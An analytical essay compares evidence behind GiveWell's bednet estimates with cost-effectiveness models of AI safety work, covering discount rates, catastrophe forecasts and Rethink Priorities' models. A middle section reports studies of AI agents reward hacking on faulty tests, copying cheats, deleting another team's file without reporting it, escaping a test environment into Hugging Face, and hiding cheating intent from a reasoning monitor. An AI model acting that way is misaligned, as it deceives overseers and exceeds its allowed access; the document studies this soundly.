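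The 2022 forum post on AI timelines argued that 1.4% was too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. The researcher Ajeya Cotra at the time gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which is 3.8% a year if spread evenly over 18 years. The median forecast in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, or 1.9% a year. The post suggested a total discount rate of 7%, which would make deworming about 45% less cost-effective. GiveWell thanked the author for the entry but did not answer the argument there.

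Those forecasts are four years old. A 50% chance within ten years would be 6.7% a year, and adding it would bring GiveWell's total to roughly 10%. Joshi calculated what a 10% rate would do to GiveWell's 2022 estimates:

| Program | Change in estimated value |
|---|---|
| Deworming (four charities) | −64% to −68% |
| Nets | −14% |
| Cash transfers | −11% |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | −9% |

Deworming loses the most because its income gains come so late. A forum post, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, similarly argues, without giving numbers, that anyone who expects rapid AI-driven growth should be less excited about programs that slowly raise incomes. Nets lose much less because GiveWell applies the 4% to income and not to the deaths that nets prevent. Even without any income gains, nets in Ituri would fall only from 16x to about 13x, which is more than twice the funding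 bar.

GiveWell said something similar when a forum user asked how its recommendations would change for someone who cared only about the next five years, or used a discount rate of roughly 10%. It replied that a 10% rate would reduce the income benefits of all four Top Charities and make deworming look worse, but that it did not expect its overall choice of Top Charities to change.

This is only half of the answer, because a 10% rate on income doesn't change the value of saving a child. If only the next five years counted, most of the 60 or so years a child gains wouldn't count. Every life-saving program would look much worse, and programs that help people immediately, such as cash transfers, would compare better.

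Outside reviewers have mostly suggested small changes to GiveWell's discount rate. Joshi tentatively recommended 4.8%, based partly on a colleague's estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe, to which AI contributed only 0.1 percentage points. The anonymous *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommended 4.3% and noted enormous uncertainty about the inputs.

### If AI leaves poor countries behind

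Most of these adjustments assume that if AI goes well, the people GiveWell tries to help will benefit. A commenter on the 2022 post doubted this and thought the poorest countries might wait years for the benefits. The author agreed that a delay would weaken the case for a higher discount rate, but did not expect a long one.

Coefficient Giving now treats this as an open question. In a 2026 call for proposals, Deena Mousa, a program officer there, described several possible futures. AI could produce decades of medical progress in a few years, leaving regulation and delivery as the main obstacles. It might speed up drug design but not clinical trials or manufacturing. Explosive economic growth could make it technically possible to end poverty, but poor people might not get a share. AI could also take over the remote work and factory jobs that have helped poor countries grow, leaving their governments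 with less tax revenue for health care.

These futures would change the value of nets in different ways. According to Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, AI is most promising for problems tied to geography, such as tropical diseases, where it could help discover drugs and vaccines. A much better malaria vaccine would leave fewer deaths for nets to prevent. If poor countries instead lose jobs and tax revenue, more children may go without nets or treatment, and a donation could save more lives than it does now.

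GiveWell's discount rate for income depends heavily on expected growth. Of that rate, 1.7 percentage points come from assuming that consumption grows by 3% a year and applying a standard formula in which extra money matters less as people get richer. The same formula gives 0% if growth stops and about 11% if consumption grows by 20% a year, the kind of growth envisioned in the 2022 post. With the other two parts of the rate unchanged, the total would be 2.3% with no growth and almost 14% with 20% growth. GiveWell applies the rate to percentage gains in income, so a 1% gain 20 years from now would count for about 63% as much as a 1% gain today with no growth, or about 8% as much with 20% growth, compared with 46% at GiveWell's current rate.

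## What evidence stands behind the numbers in AI safety models?

Cost-effectiveness models of bednets and of AI safety work need almost the same inputs. The table lists the best available source for each input.

| Input | Nets | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | Malaria death rates, from statistical models and household surveys | Chance of a catastrophe, from forecasters and surveys of experts |
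| Effect | Randomized trials, adjusted for current conditions | An assumed fall in risk for each doubling of research |
| Cost | Budgets, prices and surveys of net use | Budgets and salaries |
| Counterfactual | Staff judgment about other funders | Modelers' judgment about other funders and job applicants |
| Direction of effect | Trials found fewer deaths | Disputed, with no measurement |

Cost is the only input for which the two kinds of model have similar evidence. Outsiders have misjudged the cost of AI safety projects by factors of three and ten, but the people who ran the projects knew the real figures and could correct the estimates.

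In both cases, the estimate of what would have happened otherwise is a guess, but GiveWell deals with a few large funders and can at least see what they buy. For careers, Hazem assumes that 30% of a new researcher's work would not have been done otherwise, and cites growth at MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers. Applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers don't simply displace people who are just as good. It could equally mean the opposite, since more applicants per job would make each one easier to replace.

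### Forecasts of a catastrophe

Researchers can check malaria death rates against surveys and tissue samples, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on judgment.

The most careful attempt to collect such judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It included 89 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and 80 experts on the risks it covered. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, even though the participants argued for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments.

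The gap is large enough to reverse a comparison with GiveWell. Suppose a $1 million project removes one millionth of the risk. With 8.2 billion people at stake, it saves about 31 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.38% and about 250 if it is 3%. The same money saves about 200 lives through GiveWell.

A larger group gave higher numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The 1,321 who answered a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

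It is unclear which of these numbers a model should use. A project's value is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, so a modeler who trusts every researcher equally should use the mean, which is more than three times the median. But even the mean is an imperfect input, because the question had no deadline and the formula counts deaths, while people can lose control of their future without dying.

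The survey's results also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two descriptions are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

Newer forecasts are mostly higher, but they describe different events. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. Their answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) lists the personal estimates of three researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies.

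| Who | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% (median) |
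| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no stated deadline | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported in the press) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The last three are individuals who chose to speak publicly, so they tell us little about what most researchers think. Selection also affects group answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 survey question before the event. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean. People worried about AI were probably more likely to attend.

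Some alarming figures don't fit the formula. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports an MIT study in which 272 experts gave a 20% chance that AI would cause mass harm or acquire dangerous weapons capabilities within five years. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to privacy or democracy as catastrophes, so multiplying the 20% by 8.2 billion deaths would badly overstate expected deaths.

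Answers from AI models aren't independent evidence either. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than people's did. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written.

### How the tournament's other forecasts turned out

One way to choose between 0.38% and 3% is to see which group has been more accurate on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved.

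Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions asked about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

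This is a weak reason to trust the experts more. All four questions measured the same trend, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them. Across the 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute also found no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their view of long-term risks.

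The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which may have affected their estimate of the danger. The 2026 panel's experts thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely if progress was rapid, partly because governments and society would have less time to adapt. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% estimate before ChatGPT was released, and if they see the same connection between speed and danger, they would probably give a higher number today. Modelers who use 0.38% as a cautious estimate should keep this in mind.

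### Where the 5% per doubling comes from

There are forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe, but Hazem found no measurement of the share of that chance that safety work removes. Hazem instead used an assumption that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 5%. That figure can be traced back through a series of posts and papers, none of which contains data.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) states the basic idea, that extra work brings diminishing returns, as an expectation. Cotton-Barratt and a colleague then built an online calculator, presented in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. It asked users to estimate, by intuition, the total risk from AI and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would prevent. Its makers hoped the result would be within "a few orders of magnitude" of the truth. One commenter complained of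 now being confused about two quantities instead of one.

The 5% to 10% figure appeared in a 2022 comment on Jordan Taylor's post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. Taylor had estimated the chance that the whole field would prevent a disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. The commenter replied that this gives the average researcher's contribution, and that a newcomer adds less. If 1,000 people have some chance of preventing disaster, 500 people probably have well over half that chance.

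The commenter suggested assuming a fixed reduction for each doubling instead, and said the results might be similar to Taylor's "if we thought" a doubling was worth 5–10%. The range was an example to show how the method worked, but four years later its lower end, 5%, became the default in Hazem's calculator.

The choice of number has a large effect. With 15,000 years of research already in the total, one more year is about 0.0001 of a doubling. If a year of research costs $200,000 (an invented figure), $1 million buys five years. Using the tournament experts' 3% and counting all the work as additional:

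- At 5% per doubling: about 5,900 expected lives saved
- At 0.5% per doubling: about 590
- At 0.05% per doubling: about 59

GiveWell's figure of 200 lives falls between the last two. No observation so far rules out any of these values, or zero. For comparison, the margin of error in the bed net trials changes GiveWell's result for Ituri by at most about a fifth.

Nobody could confirm by observation that each doubling of total research lowers the risk by 5%. Hazem cites an estimate that the technical part of the field is growing by 21% a year. At that rate, total research would double about every three and a half years, and each doubling would lower a 3% risk to 2.85%. This change is far too small to notice when forecasters disagree about whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

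The decline may also not be steady. Another commenter on Taylor's post argued that progress could depend on a few exceptional people or on one organization with the right mix of talent. In that case, several doublings might achieve almost nothing and the next might achieve a lot, so a newcomer's contribution would depend mostly on where they work.

### Whether the work helps or harms

Trials of bed nets leave little doubt that the nets help. AI safety models usually assume that safety work helps too, but people in the field disagree about whether it does.

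A comment on Taylor's post describes several ways AI safety work could do harm. Researchers have an incentive to speak well of their field, which could give governments and companies false confidence. Warnings about powerful AI may inspire people to build it, and some observers think such warnings helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers might publish dangerous ideas to advance their careers. Fixing small failures could also prevent a minor disaster that would have led society to protect itself against a major one.

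Taylor replied that, given the stakes, these harms would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit. That is a good answer to most side effects but not to these, because if safety work can also raise the risk of extinction, higher stakes increase the harm as much as the benefit. The comparison then depends on how likely each is, which historians of the field could debate without being able to measure.

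### Experiments on how AI models behave

AI safety has controlled experiments, and in some ways they are better than the trials behind bednets. Researchers can test thousands of AI agents, change one sentence in their instructions and repeat the test. Bednet trials took years and can't ethically be repeated now that nets are known to save lives.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with plans recorded in advance. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

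In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

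Vaid also tested ways to reduce cheating, and these results look most like the effect of a program in a GiveWell model:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning from an honest agent | 61 of 80 agents | 12 of 80 |
| Two warnings | 61 of 80 agents | 2 of 80 |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

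Outside groups also publish cheating rates for individual models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

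The UK government's AI Security Institute also measured cheating, using 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks per model. The cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

With data like these, an evaluator could calculate the cost of reducing cheating by one percentage point and compare research projects on that basis. The estimate of the effect would come from an experiment instead of a forum comment. This is the best reply to the claim that AI safety can never have evidence like GiveWell's, and it succeeds for evidence about what changes a model's behavior.

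### From mosquito deaths to child deaths

Cheating rates are a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for what matters. GiveWell also uses a surrogate when it adjusts the results of the old trials of mosquito nets for insecticide resistance, based on how many mosquitoes the insecticide now kills in tests.

The mosquito tests are no more reliable than the AI experiments, because their results vary widely even within one country. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 games of a test of its "ability". When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The ranking of models can also change between studies. Vaid found that Claude resisted copying better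 than OpenAI's models, but cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

GiveWell can convert mosquito deaths into child deaths because earlier trials counted malaria cases and deaths among people with and without nets. The conversion is uncertain, but it adjusts an effect that researchers had already observed in children. The AI experiments lack this link to outcomes, because no study has compared the number of catastrophes under more and less cheating.

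Suppose a new training method halves cheating in every AI model, and the chance of extinction is 3%. The benefit depends heavily on this missing number, the share of that risk that falls in proportion to cheating. The last column converts the benefit to GiveWell donations at $4.1 billion per basis point.

| Share of the risk tied to cheating | Fall in the chance of extinction | Equivalent donation |
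|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 percentage points | $615 billion |
| 1% | 0.015 points | $6.2 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 points | $62 million |

Running the experiment with ten times as many agents would make the "halves" more precise, but would not help anyone choose a row.

There is some evidence that the share is above zero. Gray Swan lists reward hacking under loss of control, one of its categories of catastrophic risk. Cawley's (2026) headline gives the reasoning: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An August 2026 study by Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating on a test also led to real damage in July, when, according to the same article, OpenAI agents looking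 for the answers to a cybersecurity test escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Other results suggest a weaker connection. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% versus 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

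A surrogate can also improve while the real problem gets worse. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalized signs of cheating during training. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intent. A method like this might lower the measured rate of cheating and leave people with a more dangerous model that they trust more. Insecticide resistance is easier to detect, because researchers can count the mosquitoes that survive a test.

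### Observations that would narrow the inputs

The chance of a catastrophe should become somewhat clearer by 2030. By then people will know whether AI progress was slow or rapid. If the experts on the 2026 panel keep to their forecasts, their median estimate will be 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. More of the tournament's questions will also have answers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different views about extinction.

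Smaller disasters would also provide evidence. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Such an event would show how AI causes large-scale harm and how governments respond. It could raise or lower the estimated risk of a bigger catastrophe, since some forecasters expect the response to make one less likely.

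Records of real incidents could help connect cheating in tests to harm in the world. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and tried to deceive people. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports from public posts. A language model sorted the reports and rated 121 as severe.

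Neither collection shows how often incidents happen, because that requires knowing how many tasks each model performed. AI companies have this information. If they published it, researchers could check whether a model that cheats in 8% of Gray Swan's runs causes more harm per million tasks than one that cheats in 0.8%. Like counting malaria cases in the net trials, this would be one step closer to measuring the outcome that matters. Researchers would have to do it quickly, since companies replace their models within months. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of Vaid's experiments, already has successors.

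Evaluators could study what safety research contributes by asking companies to train otherwise identical models with and without each safety method they adopted. Testing both versions on private scenarios, as Gray Swan does, would make it harder for a method to succeed only on familiar tests. The comparison could also reveal some of the harm that critics fear, such as a method making a model easier to sell without improving its behavior. Evaluators could then estimate how much each dollar of research changes behavior, but a modeler would still have to guess how much that change lowers the risk of extinction.

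The counterfactual is the easiest input to improve. A training program such as MATS could choose at random among applicants who narrowly qualify, then follow both the accepted and the rejected. If most of the rejected applicants found similar work within a year or two, the program's contribution would be small. A funder could do the same with grants, randomizing only among the proposals it found hardest to decide on.

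## How far apart are published estimates of value per dollar?

Estimates that count only people alive today imply that a dollar spent on AI safety does as much good as between $0.40 and about $330 given to GiveWell. Counting future generations raises the top of the range to more than $10²⁵. In one model, the value can be hugely positive or hugely negative, depending on how the model treats the most extreme results.

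### People alive today

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with preparing foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, for use after a nuclear war. It estimates that AI safety work saves a life for between $16 and $12,000 in expectation, if a catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. It gives GiveWell's range at the time as $900 to $7,000.

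Their model draws its inputs at random, but multiplying the averages by hand shows how it works:

- Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe: about 5.4%
- Share of that risk removed by doubling all safety work: 3%
- Size of the field when dangerous systems arrive: 500 researchers
- Share removed by one more researcher: 3% ÷ 500 × 1.4, or 0.0084%
- Including other people the newcomer draws in (2.3 researchers in total): 0.019%
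- Fall in the chance of catastrophe: about 1 in 96,000
- Expected lives saved: about 94,000
- Cost of one career: $6 million, or $64 per life

The 1.4 accounts for diminishing returns, since the first researcher added to a field of 500 contributes more than the last one needed to double it.

The geometric midpoint of the published range is about $440 per life, seven times the $64. The averages look better because a few very favorable values raise them. For example, the share of risk that a doubling removes runs from 0.1% to 10%, with a median of about 1% but an average of 3%. If the results are skewed in the same way, there is roughly a one-in-nine chance that AI safety costs more than $5,000 per life and so does worse than GiveWell.

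The 0.1% to 10% range comes from the intuition-based calculator that Cotton-Barratt and a colleague built. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety work does harm. Denkenberger and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that food research could backfire too, and that there is no obvious reason to think either is worse. The omission may be fair when comparing two ways of preventing catastrophes, but it favors AI safety in a comparison with bednets.

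The published range of $16 to $12,000 may also be out of date. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) gave the same range in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, citing unpublished results. The 2022 paper changed several inputs, and its main results imply about $11 to $5,600 for the same 9 billion people.

The forum post on microdooms estimates the value of a career. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction, worth about $40 million in donations to GiveWell at $5,000 per life. The post has two models of what one more person adds to a field of 350:

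| Assumption | Microdooms averted | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, with equal contributions | 10 | $400 million |
| Growing to 100,000 people cuts it by 20 points, with diminishing returns | 49 | $2 billion |

Diminishing returns raise the estimate because people who join early reduce risk more than those who join later. If the field had 3,500 people instead of 350, the second model would give about 5 microdooms. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple" and assumes an AI risk above 20%. At Denkenberger and colleagues' $6 million per career, its results work out to $15 to $75 per life saved.

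Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, also leave out future generations, but they ask what a government should spend. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The same method gives about 0.6% for AI alone.

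Governments' usual standards justify spending a lot to avoid a 1% chance of death. American agencies value a life at $10 million or more, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economic analysis of how much society should spend to lower that risk. At that value, lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one basis point is worth about $190 billion to the 340 million people in the United States.

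A program can easily pass this test and still save fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell. Suppose it costs $10 billion to lower the risk by one basis point. The benefit to Americans alone is 19 times the cost. But the program saves about 500,000 lives worldwide in expectation, at $20,000 each, and GiveWell can save four times as many for the same money. The test values a life at what rich countries will pay to protect their own citizens, which is 2,000 times the lowest known cost of saving anyone, the standard GiveWell uses.

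### Counting people who don't exist yet

Shulman and Thornley avoid arguments that rely on future generations, partly because many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. Such arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They use bednets as their benchmark for how much good money can do in the near term. At $4,000 per life saved, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. They argue that the best ways of helping the far future do many times more expected good than this, mainly because so many people could live then.

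Even a small chance of a long future makes the expected number of future people large. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, with 10 billion lives per century. That chance alone makes the expected number 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, since people might settle other planets or create conscious computer programs.

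In an earlier draft of their paper, quoted in *Against longtermism*, they applied this reasoning to AI. They assumed that $1 billion could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001% and that 10¹⁵ people were still to come. A $10,000 donation would then save 100,000 lives, or one for every 10 cents. The table keeps the draft's assumption about how much $1 billion lowers the risk and changes only the number of future people. The larger populations come from the paper's scenarios, and GiveWell's cost per life saved is $5,000.

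| Who counts | Number of people | Value of $1 in GiveWell donations |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | $0.41 |
| Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | $5,000 |
| The draft's assumption | 10¹⁵ | $50,000 |
| Humanity settles the solar system | 10²⁷ | $5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | $5 × 10²⁵ |
| Digital minds fill the Milky Way | 10⁴⁵ | $5 × 10³⁴ |

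In the first row, GiveWell does more than twice as much good per dollar as AI safety spending, so the draft's case for AI safety depends entirely on benefits to people who don't exist yet.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario dominates the average number of future lives even if it is very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so the probabilities of the smaller futures hardly affect the average.

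The philosopher David Thorstad objects that calculations like these treat extinction as a danger humanity has to survive only once. Lowering the risk this century makes humanity more likely to reach the next one, where it will face new risks. To have even a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about 7 in 10 million per century. Denkenberger and colleagues put the total existential risk over the next 100 years at 16%, more than 200,000 times that level.

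If the risk stayed at 16% in every century, the future would be short:

- Expected further centuries, if humanity survives this one: 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6
- People in those centuries, at 10 billion each: about 63 billion
- Expected lives saved by removing one basis point of this century's risk: about 6 million

This is about eight times the 820,000 lives saved when only people alive today count, but far less than the trillions of times implied by 10²⁴ people. On this assumption, someone who is pessimistic about the future has less reason to care about it. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one more century's worth of lives.

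The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is unusually high but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives. Thorstad doubts that there is enough reason to expect such a large and lasting fall. But this argument removes the enormous numbers only for someone who thinks such a future is close to impossible, because even a 1% chance of a future with 10²⁴ people adds 10²² to the expected number of people.

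Thorstad also objects that the population estimates assume humanity will grow to fill the space available. The table of scenarios uses carrying capacity, the largest population a place could support. But people in rich countries have been choosing to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the population might shrink after 2100. If each generation were 30% smaller than the one before, all future generations together would be only about 3.3 times the size of the first.

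### Rethink Priorities' first model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that compared global health, animal welfare and extinction prevention in DALYs averted per $1,000. It drew each input at random 150,000 times. By default it counted only the next thousand years and assumed that humanity stays on Earth. Results from around its release put a program at GiveWell's funding bar at 21 DALYs averted per $1,000, and an AI safety project costing $8 billion to $28 billion at the equivalent of 154.

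In more than 99.6% of the runs, the AI project had no effect. The project might have failed, there might have been no catastrophe to prevent, or the catastrophe could have happened anyway. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good. Under some of the model's risk-averse settings, the estimate fell from 154 to −56.

One reader, commenting on *Rethink Priorities cross cause cost effectiveness model*, thought a thousand years was far too short a future to consider. But when Rethink Priorities allowed a longer future, the average kept switching between positive and negative between runs, and it stabilized only after billions of runs.

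For example, suppose the project determines whether humanity survives in 15 of the 150,000 runs, saving it in about 10 and destroying it in about 5. If every future were worth the same, the average would be well above zero. But in the model, humanity can spread through space at a constant speed in every direction. Doubling the speed multiplies the volume it occupies by eight, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies the total years of life by about 16. One of the 15 futures can therefore easily be worth more than the other 14 combined. If the project destroys that one, as it probably would in about 30% of batches, the average is negative.

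More runs solve this sampling problem, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how fast humanity might colonize space. Rethink Priorities found that the average depended mostly on the extreme ends of the ranges for a few inputs like this one, and it had little basis for deciding where those ranges should end. The model also assumed that the inputs were unrelated. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would have spread fastest, their expected value could be "massively negative".

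### How the 2026 model scores GiveWell

Rethink Priorities now uses a newer model to run its fund, which had distributed more than $700,000 by the end of its first round, according to its *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*. A published walkthrough, using data from March 2026, shows how the model scores GiveWell and an AI safety fund for a donor who cares about people at any time in the future but not about animals.

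The model divides each benefit into six periods, multiplies each by a factor that says how much the donor values that period, and adds them up. For GiveWell's effect on survival, the calculation is:

11,706 × 1 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.70 = about 12,900

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives effects per $1 million. The walkthrough calls the first set of numbers "lives saved", but they must be years of life, because GiveWell's figure of 13,006 would otherwise mean it saves lives for $77 each. If each child saved gains about 60 years, 13,006 years come to about 217 lives, or $4,600 per life, which is close to GiveWell's own figures. Adding the effects of less disability and higher incomes brings GiveWell's total to 20,024.

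The walkthrough scores the funds first by their plain averages and then with a rule that discounts the most favorable results:

| Fund | Plain average | With top results discounted |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |

### Why the AI fund's score turns negative

The rule first sorts the simulated results from worst to best. Everything up to the 97.5th percentile keeps its full weight. Above that, the weight falls quickly:

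- 98th percentile: 22%
- 98.5th percentile: 5%
- 99th percentile: 1%
- 99.9th percentile and above: zero

The formula between the 97.5th and 99.9th percentiles is e^(−3.07 × (p − 97.5)), where p is the percentile. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.98.

The rule is meant to avoid trusting a few extremely optimistic simulations, but it leaves the worst results at full weight. Suppose that in 1,000 simulations a project gains 100 points in ten, loses 100 points in eight and has no effect in the rest. The average is +0.2. All ten gains are in the top 1%, so the rule removes almost all of them and the average falls to about −0.8. Removing the bottom 1% as well would bring the average close to zero.

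A project can get a negative score even when its most likely outcome is no effect. In the example, the project does nothing 98.2% of the time, and its negative score comes entirely from eight rare disasters. Rethink Priorities instead attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome as "slightly harmful".

For the AI fund, the scores imply that the rule removed gains of about 2.8 × 10³¹ and left net losses of about 2.7 × 10³¹. The original score of 1.1 × 10³⁰ was the small difference between these two amounts. The plain average would have been zero if the gains had been 4% smaller, and negative if harms had counted 5% more than benefits. One of the model's other settings multiplies harms by five.

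The biosecurity and nuclear funds also turn negative, but their plain averages are much less fragile. The losses left after discounting are only about 4% as large as the gains the rule removed. The AI fund differs because the model gives AI safety work a much higher ratio of expected harm to expected benefit. No one can measure the ratio of gains to losses to within 4%.

GiveWell loses only 1% because even its best simulated results aren't many times better than its typical ones.

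Rethink Priorities says the rule's exact threshold is also a judgment call, and that a different one would have produced different results. If the rule began at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 97.5th, it would leave more of the gains in place, and the AI fund's score might stay positive. The published averages don't show at what threshold the score would change sign.

### What an exponent of 30 assumes

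Almost all of the value of the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds comes from the last of the six periods, which begins 500 years from now. For that period, the model's estimate for funds that prevent extinction is around 10³² years of life per $1 million.

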